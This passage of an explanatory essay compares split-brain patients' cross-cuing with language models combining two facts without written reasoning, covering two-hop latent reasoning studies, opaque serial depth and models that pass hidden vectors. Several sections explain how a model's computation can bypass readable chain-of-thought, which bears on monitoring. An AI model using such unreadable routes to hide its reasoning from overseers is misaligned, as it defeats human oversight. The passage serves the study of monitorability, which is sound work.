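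### Choosing a task that two separate answers cannot pass

A good test of joint access needs a correct answer that differs from the two contents placed side by side. Adding two digits works. If one part of a system writes 4 and another writes 7, the page may show 47, but it will not show 11. Asking the system to list both digits would be a poor test, because each part could write its own digit.

In the TAX and ABLE test, the answer "taxable" is weaker evidence of joint access than it seems. If one hemisphere writes TAX and the other adds ABLE on the same line, the paper will show the whole word even though neither hemisphere may have read it. A patient whose hemispheres can both speak might say the word aloud in the same way. A better test would use CAR and PET and ask the patient to draw what the whole word names. If each hemisphere drew only its own word, the paper would show a car and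 an animal instead of a carpet.

The response format also affects which kinds of cross-cuing are possible. *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, a philosophy blog post, discusses a patient who is shown KEY on one side and RING on the other. The patient can indicate each word by choosing a picture, but gives no sign of having seen KEY-RING. A drawing would be a poor test of this pair, since a key beside a ring looks much like a key ring. Asking the patient to choose one picture from an array would prevent the hemispheres from assembling the answer on paper, but a short array would make it easier to succeed with a yes-or-no cue. An open-ended drawing avoids that problem but lets both hemispheres add to the same picture.

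For this reason, experimenters who use drawings should choose emergent pairs, hide the page from the patient, and check that each hemisphere can form the same compounds when it receives both words. Tests of language models need equivalent controls, since a model can also combine information by reading text it has already written.

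## The dispute over patients who respond to the whole visual field

According to the textbook account, a split-brain patient can respond to a picture on the left only with the left hand, and to a picture on the right only with the right hand or in speech. The psychologist Yair Pinto and his colleagues tested this in two patients, D.D.C. and D.D.V., over several years. Scans had confirmed that the callosum was completely cut in both. But Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) reported in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* that the patients could respond to stimuli anywhere in the visual field, aloud or with either hand.

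Jarrett (2017), in *Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks*, describes five experiments with the same design. A dot, a shape, a tilted rectangle or a picture of an object appeared on one side of the screen, and the patient had to report whether something was there, where it was, how it was tilted or what it was. He chose from set options, answering with his left hand in some runs, with his right in some and aloud in others. An eye tracker checked that he was looking at the centre of the screen.

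The side on which the stimulus appeared affected accuracy in most of the tasks, but the way patients responded did not. De Haan and colleagues report that one patient matched pictures to a sample much better on the left and matched pictures to words much better on the right, as would be expected if each hemisphere saw separately. But his left-side advantage for matching pictures remained when he answered aloud or with his right hand, although on the textbook account neither response should have had access to stimuli on the left. Confidence ratings showed the same pattern, and the way patients responded had no effect even on trials where they felt sure.

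None of these tasks required joint access, because each answer depended on one stimulus. When the patients had to compare a stimulus on the left with one on the right, they failed, as most split-brain patients do. Pinto's team concluded that the surgery had divided perception but left one conscious agent, who receives two streams of visual information and cannot combine them. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film whose sound is out of sync with the picture. Oxford University Press' *Conscious unity, split perception* (2017) points out that the conclusion conflicts with two leading theories of consciousness, global workspace theory and integrated information theory. According to both theories, a single conscious agent depends on extensive communication between regions of the cortex.

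### What a cue could carry

Later in 2017, Lukas Volz and Michael Gazzaniga suggested that the hemispheres had been cuing each other. Pinto, Lamme and de Haan rejected this in *Cross-cueing cannot explain unified control in split-brain patients* (2017), and Volz, Hillyard and colleagues replied in *Unifying control over the body* (2018).

The 2018 letter distinguishes locating a stimulus from identifying it. A tiny movement of the eyes or face could signal to one hemisphere where the other had seen something, but an object's identity would be much harder to convey. Cuing should therefore let a patient report where objects on the left are, by voice or right hand, but not what they are. Volz and colleagues say that this is exactly what happened, though they made the prediction after seeing the results. Their account also conflicts with the report by Pinto's team that identification was well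 above chance for every way of responding. The patient was much worse at matching words to pictures on the left than on the right, so the two sides may be judging the same weak scores differently, one as above chance and the other as a failure to identify.

Pinto's side also argued that a cue carries about one bit, too little for most of their tasks. That is a reasonable limit for a twitch, but an eye movement has a direction and a size, so a single one could indicate any of several positions. The patients also chose from set options, so a cue only had to indicate the right option, not describe the picture. With two options on a screen that both hemispheres can see, one bit is enough even if the picture is new on every trial. The large number of different stimuli in the 2017 experiments therefore does less to rule out cross-cuing than it appears to.

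Speed is a better argument against cuing. The patients pointed to a location about as quickly with the hand on the opposite side as with the hand on the same side, and Pinto, Lamme and de Haan argued that a cue would have slowed them down. Volz and colleagues answered that the patients had had years to practise. They suggested that someone who walks or drives without a callosum needs to get the position of a sudden obstacle to both hemispheres quickly. But even a well-practised cue has to travel out to a muscle and back. In 1971, Gazzaniga and Hillyard found that two patients took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer to choose aloud between two numbers when the number was on the left. A short delay could have gone undetected in the pointing times, but probably not one that long unless the times varied a great deal.

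The pointing times have another weakness as evidence, because the hemisphere that saw the target may have moved the hand itself. Spoken answers do not have this problem, and a delay in them would have strongly suggested cuing or some other kind of transfer. Pinto's team did not report response times for the spoken answers.

The two sides also disagree about whether patients would learn to cue. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, argue that patients have no reason to learn, because ordinary head and eye movements let both hemispheres see the whole scene. But L.B. admitted that he counted silently until a number stood out, a strategy he is unlikely to have needed at home. Years of laboratory tests may have given patients enough reason to learn such strategies.

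Some abilities are very hard to attribute to any cue. De Haan and colleagues describe experiments in which two dots flashed, one on each side of the midline. Split-brain patients could distinguish pairs that looked like a single moving dot from pairs that flashed together or too far apart in time to look like motion. A muscle movement could cue this judgment only if it preserved the timing of the flashes to within a fraction of a second. Patients could also judge whether two sloping lines, one in each field, would meet if extended across the gap or would run parallel. That requires more precise information about position than a twitch is likely to provide. These results suggest that some visual information crosses inside the brain, though they do not show that D.D.C. used the same route to report a picture.

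### Routes inside the brain

Nerve connections beneath the cortex could carry a rough signal about location between the hemispheres without an outward cue to relay it. Colwyn Trevarthen proposed this in 1968 after studying split-brain monkeys, and suggested that the signal crossed through the midbrain. The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes, receives visual information from both hemispheres and sends information to both. Such a signal would explain why patients can say where an object is but cannot compare its shape with that of another.

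Both sides accept that this may happen. Volz and colleagues list it as one alternative to a single conscious agent, and Pinto's side prefers it to cuing as an explanation. They disagree about what it would mean. A rough signal about location could pass between two conscious agents as easily as between two parts of one.

Control of a hand by the hemisphere on the same side is a more limited explanation, because it cannot account for answers given aloud. Volz and colleagues cite early work suggesting that each hemisphere has enough influence over both arms for simple pointing. Pinto, Villa and colleagues dismiss the idea, arguing that there is little evidence for such control over the finer movements that pointing requires. De Haan and colleagues consider the matter unsettled. Recordings from the surface of the brain show activity related to the same-side arm, but they do not show that a hemisphere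 could direct that arm on its own.

Schechter and Bayne (2021), in *Consciousness after split-brain surgery*, concluded that it is unclear which of these mechanisms operated in D.D.C., and that unified action would not by itself show unified experience. Volz and colleagues argued for two streams of consciousness. In one experiment they cite, split-brain patients remembered two sequences of visual patterns, one in each field, and could match either to a later sequence, while people with intact brains could not remember both. In another, patients searched for a target about twice as fast when the display was divided between the two fields, while healthy volunteers were no faster. These results are good reasons to think that the hemispheres process visual information independently, but they are weaker evidence about consciousness, because much independent processing happens without awareness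 in a healthy brain.

De Haan and colleagues, who come from both sides of the dispute, agreed that the evidence was insufficient and proposed a test without outward behaviour. The patient would choose one of four options and signal the choice by imagining a particular activity, while a scanner read each hemisphere's choice separately. Two independent agents with no shared preferences would agree only one time in four. If the patient kept still, the design would also prevent cross-cuing, because neither hemisphere would produce anything the other could perceive. Frequent agreement would be harder to interpret, since a signal passing between the hemispheres beneath the cortex could produce it.

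### Poor matching and a second attempt in sequence

If information from either field can reach speech and both hands, as the 2017 results suggested, it is strange that a patient cannot say whether two shapes are the same. Pinto, Villa and colleagues studied D.D.C. again to find out why.

In their first experiment, two shapes appeared together for 120 milliseconds, and D.D.C. said whether they were the same. Each was a square, a circle or a triangle, and half the pairs matched. He did better than chance when both shapes were in the same visual field, but not when they were in different fields. Yet he was highly confident on 52 per cent of the trials across the midline, compared with 21 per cent of those within one field, and said the trials across the midline were much easier.

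Some of that confidence may come from the shapes' positions. In the pairs across the midline, both shapes were 7 degrees from the centre of gaze, while each pair within one field included a shape 21 degrees out, where vision is poor. Healthy people also tend to find the central pairs easier. But D.D.C.'s confidence was related to his accuracy only on the pairs within one field, so he seems not to have known that he was guessing on the pairs across the midline. Pinto and colleagues suggest that the callosum normally joins the two fields automatically, and that D.D.C. still relied on this process because he had no sign that it had stopped working.

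They then designed a task that he could not do at a glance. A square or a circle appeared in one field. After a pause, an X or a question mark appeared in the same field or the opposite one. D.D.C. had to answer aloud, saying "X" if it was an X and naming the earlier shape if it was a question mark.

| Trials | Both stimuli in one field | Stimuli in opposite fields | Expected from the second stimulus alone |
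|---|---|---|---|
| All trials | 74.2% | 80.8% | 75% |
| Question-mark trials only | 58.7% | 68.7% | 50% |

The last column is not in the paper, but it helps in interpreting the others. Someone who saw only the second stimulus would get every X right and half the question marks, scoring 75 per cent, so the overall score of 80.8 per cent is not impressive. On the question-mark trials, of which there were at most 48, D.D.C. scored 68.7 per cent across the fields. If all 48 counted, someone guessing between the two shapes would do that well less than one time in a hundred, so some information probably did get across.

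Pinto and colleagues describe his memory of the first shape as "almost perfect", which is hard to reconcile with these figures. They also report that both question-mark scores were far above chance. With so few trials, 58.7 per cent could be far above chance only if chance were one in three, since the response screen showed three options. But a patient who recognises the question mark has only two plausible answers left. If chance is therefore 50 per cent, his score within one field could easily be luck, so it means little that he did equally well across the fields.

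### Integration or relay

D.D.C. could have succeeded in this task by cuing himself. The second stimulus appeared only after the experimenter had checked D.D.C.'s gaze and pressed a key. During that pause, the hemisphere that had seen the shape could have moved the tongue slightly, as if to say "circle", and the other hemisphere could have felt the movement. When the question mark appeared, the hemisphere that saw it would already have the answer. A single yes-or-no cue would be enough, even if it were unreliable, because 68.7 per cent accuracy between two options requires only about a tenth of a bit per trial.

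Pinto and colleagues consider this unlikely. They argue that the responding hemisphere would have to question the other one whenever a question mark appeared, and that the patient would notice himself doing so. But it would not need to ask if the cue came before the second stimulus. They also point out that a partially split patient had failed a matching task with a delay, so extra time alone is not enough. This is a fair point, but she was a different patient doing a different task, and D.D.C. had been told in advance that he might have to name the shape.

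A slow, deliberate relay between hemispheres is possible. De Haan and colleagues describe a demonstration in which Donald and Valerie MacKay flashed a digit to the right hemisphere of a patient known as Joe. He guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the number was higher or lower, until he said the right one. De Haan and colleagues note that even here, Joe may have known the digit all along and used the pointing to help him find the word.

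The scores also combine two different situations. When the shape was on the left and the question mark on the right, the speaking hemisphere needed to know which shape the other had seen. When the shape was on the right, the speaking hemisphere had already seen it and only needed to know whether an X had appeared on the left. Even a crude signal could have been enough for that, because the question mark was about four times as bright as the background and the X was slightly darker than it. D.D.C. could have scored 87 per cent in this easier direction, guessed in the other, and still averaged about 68.7 per cent. Separate scores for the two directions would show whether information about the shape itself ever crossed between the hemispheres.

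If information did cross between the hemispheres, its route is still unknown. Pinto and colleagues suggest that the information was abstract, perhaps the idea of a circle or the word for it, and that it probably crossed beneath the cortex. A silently mouthed word would fit their description just as well. They tracked D.D.C.'s eyes but do not describe recording his muscle activity, which Volz and colleagues had recommended for this reason. Having him repeat an unrelated word during the pause would be a simpler check, since it would make silent naming difficult without interfering with the midbrain.

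### Patients with a few fibres left

All of this assumes that D.D.C.'s hemispheres were disconnected at the cortex. In the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017), Pinto said he planned to test more patients to see whether his findings held. A group that includes Volz and Gazzaniga has since studied a new set of patients, one of whom shows how much difference a small remnant of the callosum can make.

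The surgeon had meant to cut the whole callosum of a patient known as B.T., but stopped when an artery became congested, leaving about a centimetre of fibres at the back (Fernandez, 2025, *New findings in split-brain science*). Six years later, B.T. showed no sign of disconnection. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* reports that he counted fingers correctly on all four trials in each visual field, and correctly judged whether the numbers on the two sides were the same on nine of ten trials. With his eyes covered, he felt a touch on one hand and showed the matching place on the other on all ten trials. The researchers had expected him to pass the visual tests, because the rear of the callosum carries visual fibres, but not the tests of touch.

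Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, studied the same group at rest. They measured how closely activity in the two hemispheres rose and fell together, and compared the patients with 100 healthy adults. Petrova (2025) reports in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication* that four of the patients had a complete cut, one had about 62 per cent of the callosum left, and B.T. had about 10 per cent. In both patients with surviving fibres, coordination between the hemispheres was much like that in the healthy adults. In the other four, it had largely broken down.

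A surgeon's intention to cut the whole callosum is therefore poor evidence that a patient's hemispheres are disconnected, and so is an estimate that most of it is gone. Many of the classic experiments took place before scans could reveal a remnant of this size. The film of material near the rear of L.B.'s callosum now looks more important, because that is where B.T.'s fibres survived. It is still unclear how small a remnant can keep the hemispheres connected. V.P. had surviving fibres at both ends but could not compare even simple features across the midline. Patients with only the rear portion left have also failed some tests, though some of them were tested within months of surgery.

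A hidden remnant like B.T.'s does not explain D.D.C. well, however. B.T. could compare what he saw on the two sides, which D.D.C. cannot do. The anterior commissure, a smaller bundle connecting the hemispheres, was also mostly gone in D.D.C. but intact in the new patients.

Three of the new patients with a complete cut took the behavioural tests, and they did not show the unified responses that Pinto's team had found. One, T.J., located touches on the same hand on all 26 trials, but on the opposite hand on only 4 of 30. The researchers suggest that cross-cuing may explain the earlier results, but their evidence for this is thin. They did not ask the patients to point to a flash in the opposite visual field, which was one of the clearest successes in 2017, and some of their tests had only three to five trials. Another patient, N.R., named three of five objects in his left hand. The researchers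 counted this as chance because they assumed that a guesser would be right one time in five, but a patient who does not know which objects to expect would rarely guess even one.

The new results also count against the idea that connections beneath the cortex can generally replace the callosum. All the new patients had those connections, but only the ones with surviving callosal fibres passed every test. In a 2025 Cognitive Neuroscience Society abstract, simulated cuts in healthy brains led to the same conclusion about large networks. A rough signal about location would not need a large network, though. Some sensory and motor networks stayed coordinated after a complete cut, and in another abstract for the society, the same group has begun to examine whether shared outside input could be the reason. For example, activity in both hemispheres may rise and fall together during a film without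 any signal passing between them.

Time since surgery could explain why D.D.C. differs from the new patients with a complete cut. The three who took the behavioural tests did so between six months and three years after the operation. Discover reports that the patients in the 2017 study had their operations decades earlier, and that Pinto's team acknowledged these patients might have developed new ways to share information. According to Fernandez, the researchers have started to follow patients over time. If patients gradually become able to respond across the midline, the spoken response times and muscle recordings missing from the earlier work could show whether they are learning to cue themselves or to make better use of their remaining connections.

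## Language models combining two facts with and without written reasoning

Cutting the corpus callosum removes the main route between the hemispheres inside the brain, so when a patient combines information from both sides, an outward cue is an obvious possible explanation. A language model that reads two facts in one text has an internal route to both, because its attention layers can draw directly on the cached activations of each, whatever the model has written in between.

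Written reasoning by a model is therefore weaker evidence of a relay than a drawing by a patient. The two cases are most alike when two instances of a model each hold one fact and exchange only text. Neither instance can read the other's cached activations, so they can combine the facts only through the text they exchange.

The confound is also serious when a model learned two facts from separate documents. The facts are spread through its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than in its input, so the model has to retrieve each one before it can combine them. It may be able to use the first fact to find the second only by writing the first down. Some tasks also need more sequential steps than a single pass allows, so the model has to rely on text it has written.

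Even within one text, attention carries information inside the model only from earlier positions to later ones, so the activations at the first content cannot reflect a second content that comes later. The model has to combine the two at some position after both, using whatever layers remain there.

### How much a token carries

A token carries about 17 bits, far more than a patient's cues. J.W.'s accuracy fell as the set of digits grew, which suggested that only about two bits were getting across. The same method would not detect information relayed through text. The set would need more than 100,000 items before a single token could no longer identify each one, and a model's written reasoning can run to thousands of tokens.

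An internal state has far more storage space than a written token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the dimensions of a typical design, with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and internal states of 2,048 numbers each. One token from that vocabulary carries at most 17.2 bits. If each number takes up 16 bits, one internal state takes up 32,768 bits, about 1,900 times as much. The usable information is smaller than this, since small changes in most of those numbers make no difference to what the model does. Still, an internal state can hold "Japan" together with the runner-up candidates and which fact about the country is needed, while the token "Japan" keeps only the name.

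For most two-fact questions, the model only needs to pass along a name. The internal route's greater capacity would matter more if the model had to combine contents that are hard to put into words, such as the exact shades of two colours. Text has less capacity than the internal route, so its capacity does not explain why a model answers questions about spouses and birthplaces with written reasoning but fails without it.

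### How many steps fit into a single pass

Written reasoning can still help, because the model can process its own text again from the bottom layer, which it cannot do with cached activations. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes written reasoning as a form of working memory.

Brown-Cohen and his colleagues at Google DeepMind measure the limits of a single pass using circuit depth, an idea from the theory of computation. They treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, each taking at most two numbers. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain in which every operation has to wait for the one before. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only three, because four pairs can be added at once, then two pairs, then one. Following eight clues, each giving the location of the next, would ordinarily take eight steps in sequence, however many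 people helped.

*Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest such chain that does not pass through anything a person could read, such as a token. For a standard transformer this is the depth of a single pass. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for it:

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the number of values in an internal state and *S* is the length of the text in tokens, with each logarithm rounded up. A model with 60 layers and 4,096 values in each internal state, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60 to the depth, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. Depth also grows slowly with the size of the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the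 largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth (11,662 against 4,490).

Written reasoning allows a longer chain of operations because each pass can use the tokens written in earlier passes. If a model writes 100 tokens before its answer, the longest chain can be about 100 times as long as in one pass, but it has to go through those tokens. The model doesn't have to write down every step. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model able to take two steps of reasoning for each one it writes could reason twice as far in the same amount of text. A correct answer after some written reasoning may therefore depend partly on information relayed through the text and partly on information combined inside the model.

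There are also formal proofs of the limit. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) summarises a proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that transformers without written reasoning can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which a circuit of fixed depth can handle however long the input becomes. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that intermediate tokens enlarge the class. These proofs concern inputs that grow without limit, so it is less clear what they mean for an actual model with a hundred layers and a question of twenty words.

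A two-fact question requires two retrievals, and a single pass can include thousands of sequential operations. If a model cannot answer such a question without first writing out its reasoning, lack of depth is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Invented facts in separate documents

Balesni, Korbak and Evans wanted questions that a model could answer only by combining two facts. Real facts allow shortcuts like the one from Mount Fuji to Tokyo, so the researchers invented 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They taught the individual facts to two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and to OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples.

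For 450 of the chains, the training examples also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both immediately and with written reasoning, so that the models had a chance to learn to combine the facts. For the other 243 chains, the models saw only the separate facts in training, and the experimenters tested them on the combined questions. An immediate answer counted only if it gave the city without naming the spouse, because writing the name would have let the model use its own text to link the two facts.

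The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. With written reasoning, they also did well on the combined questions, although GPT-4o did worse than its smaller version. Without written reasoning, all four models scored at chance, which is close to zero with so many possible cities. Accuracy might have missed a faint tendency towards the right city, so the experimenters also measured how much probability the two open models gave to the correct answer. This probability was about the same as for answers shuffled at random between questions.

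This is the clearest case of a model behaving like a patient with a severed corpus callosum. The model can use each fact alone and can combine the two when it writes out its reasoning, but without written reasoning it shows no sign of combining them.

The placement of the facts across layers does not seem to explain the failure. A single pass can use "Russ is married to Hay" to find Hay's birthplace only if it retrieves the marriage in a lower layer than the birthplace. If facts were scattered at random, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should have been around 50 per cent. The experimenters also trained the first facts into Llama's lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but this did not help. Rewarding the model for forming an internal representation of the spouse when it read the question did not help either. It learned to do so for the training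 questions but not for new ones.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model has difficulty because it learns the middle term in a different form for each fact. It learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, and to respond to "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. Inside a single pass, the output form may be unsuitable for starting the second retrieval. Writing the name down converts it into the input form. If this is right, writing helps the model in the same way that drawing helped the patient who could name an object only after seeing his own sketch of it.

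A later result fits this explanation. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models combine two facts reliably when the second retrieval resembles ones in their training, and fail when it does not, even though they have stored both facts correctly. Training on using a fact as the second step seems to matter as much as storing the fact.

### Facts learned together, or with one already familiar

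Using the same invented facts, Balesni and colleagues found that Llama's immediate answers rose above chance when both facts in a chain appeared in the same training document. Accuracy fell when facts about three other couples separated the two, and it returned to chance with ten other couples, although the model still gave the correct answer slightly more probability than a random one.

These successes may not be conjunctive reports, because if "Russ", "Hay" and "Showing" always appear together in that order, a model can learn to associate "Russ" with "Showing" directly. The experimenters offer this as a likely explanation. The answer would then depend on a single learned association, much as a patient who has read only "arrow" may add a bow.

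The better evidence comes from mixing invented facts with real ones. The experimenters taught Llama that the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala, and relied on what the model had already stored about Scala. No document could have linked Nadia to Scala's creator. Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama recalled the new fact more than 99 per cent of the time and the familiar one about 65 per cent of the time. Its immediate answers to the combined questions were right about 20 per cent of the time. If it had always combined the facts it could recall, it would have been right about 64 per cent of the time, so it correctly answered roughly three in ten of the questions for which it had both facts.

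Even a score of twenty per cent shows that an eight-billion-parameter model can combine two separately learned facts without writing anything. The total failure with two invented facts must then come partly from how the models learned them. Balesni and colleagues tested whether the learning rate, the number of repetitions or the use of paraphrases explained the difference, and none did.

### Both facts in the prompt

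When the facts are in the prompt, a model doesn't have to recall them, and combining them without written reasoning should work best. Balesni and colleagues gave Llama the facts about one couple mixed with those about ten others, and its immediate answers were sometimes right. The baseline for comparison is about 9 per cent, because a model that picks one of the eleven cities in the prompt at random will be right one time in eleven.

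*Physics of Language Models* used a simpler version with models trained from scratch. In seven short sentences, the prompt gives three people's birth years, says that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of them, and asks for the birth year of one of the second three. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3 per cent of the time. Most of the models, including some with eight billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, did little better than that. Only the eight-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50 per cent, which is what a model would score if it combined the facts on a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

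A model may therefore be unable to use an inner route even when it is open, but this difficulty does not persist in larger models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was tested without written reasoning on prompts that contained lookup tables and repeated both the tables and the question several times. It answered every question that needed two or three lookups correctly, and more than 75 per cent of those that needed four. Repetition probably helps because attention only reaches earlier text. If the question comes after the tables, the activations at each table can reflect the question only when the tables are repeated.

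### Natural facts and newer models

Tests with invented facts may underestimate a model's ability to combine facts, since most of what it has stored comes from its original training. Tests with natural facts may overestimate that ability, because the model can use shortcuts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) therefore removed every question whose first term and answer might have appeared together in the training text, as well as questions a model could guess from a partial match. One of their example questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born.

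In their tests, the best models combined the facts on 80 per cent of questions when the middle term was a country, but on only 5 per cent when it was a year, as in the Johansson example. A name can hint at a country but not at a year, and some of these hints may have survived the filtering. Even so, the depth of the model cannot explain a difference this large between questions with the same number of steps. Yang and colleagues also found that the models formed an internal representation of the middle term more often for the kinds of question they answered well.

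Newer models do much better on a harder mix of questions about natural facts. A typical two-fact question asks which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death, and a three-fact question requires recalling one more fact. The table gives the share of correct immediate answers.

| Model | Two-fact questions | Three-fact questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
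| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Guessing cannot explain the higher scores. Always giving the most common answer to a type of question would be right less than 5 per cent of the time, and so would always guessing the most common middle term. The questions join facts that seldom occur together, and they avoid descriptions that almost identify the middle term, such as "the 17th US president". An answer preceded by any reasoning counts as wrong. Missing knowledge does not explain the wrong answers, since Opus 4.5, a close relative of Opus 4, answers 99.7 per cent of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8 per cent of the combined ones when it can reason in writing.

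The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were obtained with filler text, the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. Without it, Gemini's scores fall to 46 and 18 per cent, and Opus 4's to 17 and 5 per cent. There is a small chance that Gemini used hidden written reasoning, because Google does not let users turn it off. However, Gemini's near-chance score on four-fact questions suggests that it did not, because written reasoning would have made those questions easy.

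OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can combine longer chains of facts. One question starts from Belgrade, whose airport bears an inventor's name. The model must count the letters in his surname and give the element with that atomic number. Longer versions describe Belgrade indirectly, each adding a step at the start. The table compares Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

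| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each row is a single question asked 20 or 50 times, so the percentages measure how consistently the model answers that question, not how many such questions it can answer. Surnames usually have four to ten letters, which leaves only about seven elements to guess from, so Sol's 30 per cent may just reflect a favourite guess. Astra's scores are harder to explain by guessing, because the answer is the same in every row. A fixed guess would have scored equally well throughout, but Astra's accuracy fell as the chain grew longer, as expected if it was working through the steps. OpenAI's software recorded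 no reasoning tokens on any of these runs.

Two-fact questions about natural facts are a poor way to show that current models need written reasoning. A model that writes "Tesla died at 86" before naming the element with that atomic number may be reading the age from its own sentence, but it may well have been able to name the element without writing the sentence first.

### When an immediate answer fails

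A wrong immediate answer may mean only that the model failed to retrieve one of the two facts, since a model can have a fact stored without retrieving it on a given occasion. If Llama never retrieved Russ's marriage while reading the question, that fact was not available to combine with the other, just as a stimulus is not available to a patient who blinks during the flash. Such a trial can't show whether the model could have used both facts together.

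The model may also combine the facts and then fail at a later step. This seems to happen when a question asks for the element whose atomic number is the sum of two numbers, such as someone's age at death and the number of plays Shakespeare wrote. Adding the numbers closely matches joint access because some process must have both at once, whereas in a chain the first fact may no longer be needed after it has led to the second. When Opus 4.5 answers immediately, with the question repeated five times, it gets 85.7 per cent right if asked only for the sum, but 7.3 per cent if asked for the element. Gemini 3 Pro, with filler text, falls from 89 to 36 per cent.

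An experimenter who used only the element questions would conclude that Opus 4.5 can hardly ever bring two retrieved numbers together. The sums show that it usually can. What it lacks is a way to use the total for one more retrieval before it has to answer. (The two sets of questions did not draw on exactly the same facts, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of 78 points.)

An improvement with written reasoning also doesn't prove that the model relayed a fact through the text. Writing "Hay" puts the middle term back into the input, but it also gives the model more passes to compute. Opus 4's score on two-fact questions rose from 17 to 31 per cent with only a count to 300 added, which contains no information about the question. Some of the benefit of written reasoning could therefore come from extra computation, with the facts themselves passing through cached activations. Distinguishing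 this from relaying facts through the text requires changing the content of the text.

### Models that feed back vectors instead of words

Some models feed their intermediate results back to the bottom layer without turning them into words. In Coconut, a design from researchers at Meta, the model skips choosing a token and uses the internal state at its top layer, a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers, directly as the next input. After several rounds it goes back to producing words.

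Feeding a vector back to the model's input falls between a relay through text and combination within a single pass. As with written reasoning, the model can run repeatedly and so work through a chain too long for one pass. But the vector never appears in the written output, so it is not outward behaviour, and it retains far more than the name of the middle term. The equivalent in a split-brain patient would be something like a surviving bundle of nerve fibres that ran from the end of one process back to its beginning.

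If a language model answers a two-fact question without first writing any reasoning, cross-cuing through words cannot explain the answer. The model may still have used the facts one after the other. That would count as joint access if the objection to a relay is that it goes outside the system, but not if the objection is that it takes several steps.

Continuous vectors also remove the limit on unwritten reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that if nobody can interpret the vectors, opaque serial depth grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so 100 rounds allow roughly 100 times the depth of a single pass. This condition matters for Google's DiffusionGemma, which drafts many tokens in parallel and revises them over a series of steps, passing internal information from one step to the next. By the calculations in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the model's opaque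 serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if that information is unreadable, but only 1.1 times if it is readable.

There is some evidence that unwritten rounds of reasoning can replace written reasoning on two-fact questions. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) tested a method that carries intermediate reasoning forward in a model's internal states. The method scored about as well as written reasoning, including on questions whose facts the model had learned through fine-tuning, and clearly better than the other methods without written steps. This suggests that the models in the experiments with invented facts lacked a way to return intermediate results to the lower layers, and that writing is only one way to provide it.

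A looped transformer sends its internal state through the same layers more than once before choosing a token, so it can reach a fact stored in a low layer again on the second pass. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* proposes looping as a remedy for the failures it describes. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a design of this kind, although OpenAI says it limited the looping. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They add that the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

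That is a small increase for such a large improvement in immediate answers. Looping may help more than one would expect from the depth figure, because it lets the model use the same stored facts at a second stage, but better training could also explain the improvement. OpenAI has not published enough about the design to tell.

The routes differ in how much information they carry at each step and where that information goes. The figures in the table assume the dimensions given by Brown-Cohen and colleagues and 16 bits per number.

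| Route | Most it can hold per step | Leads back to the lowest layers? | Appears as text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written token | 17 bits | Yes | Yes |
| Cached activations | Thousands of numbers across the layers | No | No |
| Continuous vector | 32,768 bits | Yes | No |
| Loop within a single pass | 32,768 bits at each position | Yes, if the loop includes them | No |

A model can also carry information through several channels at once. Sheffield and colleagues discuss a proposed design, the full-bandwidth transformer, that passes a continuous vector alongside its ordinary tokens. They count its depth along the vector's path, no matter how readable the text is. Such a model's written reasoning could name every intermediate fact in the right order while the vector carried those same facts to the answer.

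## What happens when a model's written reasoning is altered or replaced

To test whether a model uses a fact from its written reasoning to reach its answer, experimenters change the text and check whether the answer changes too.

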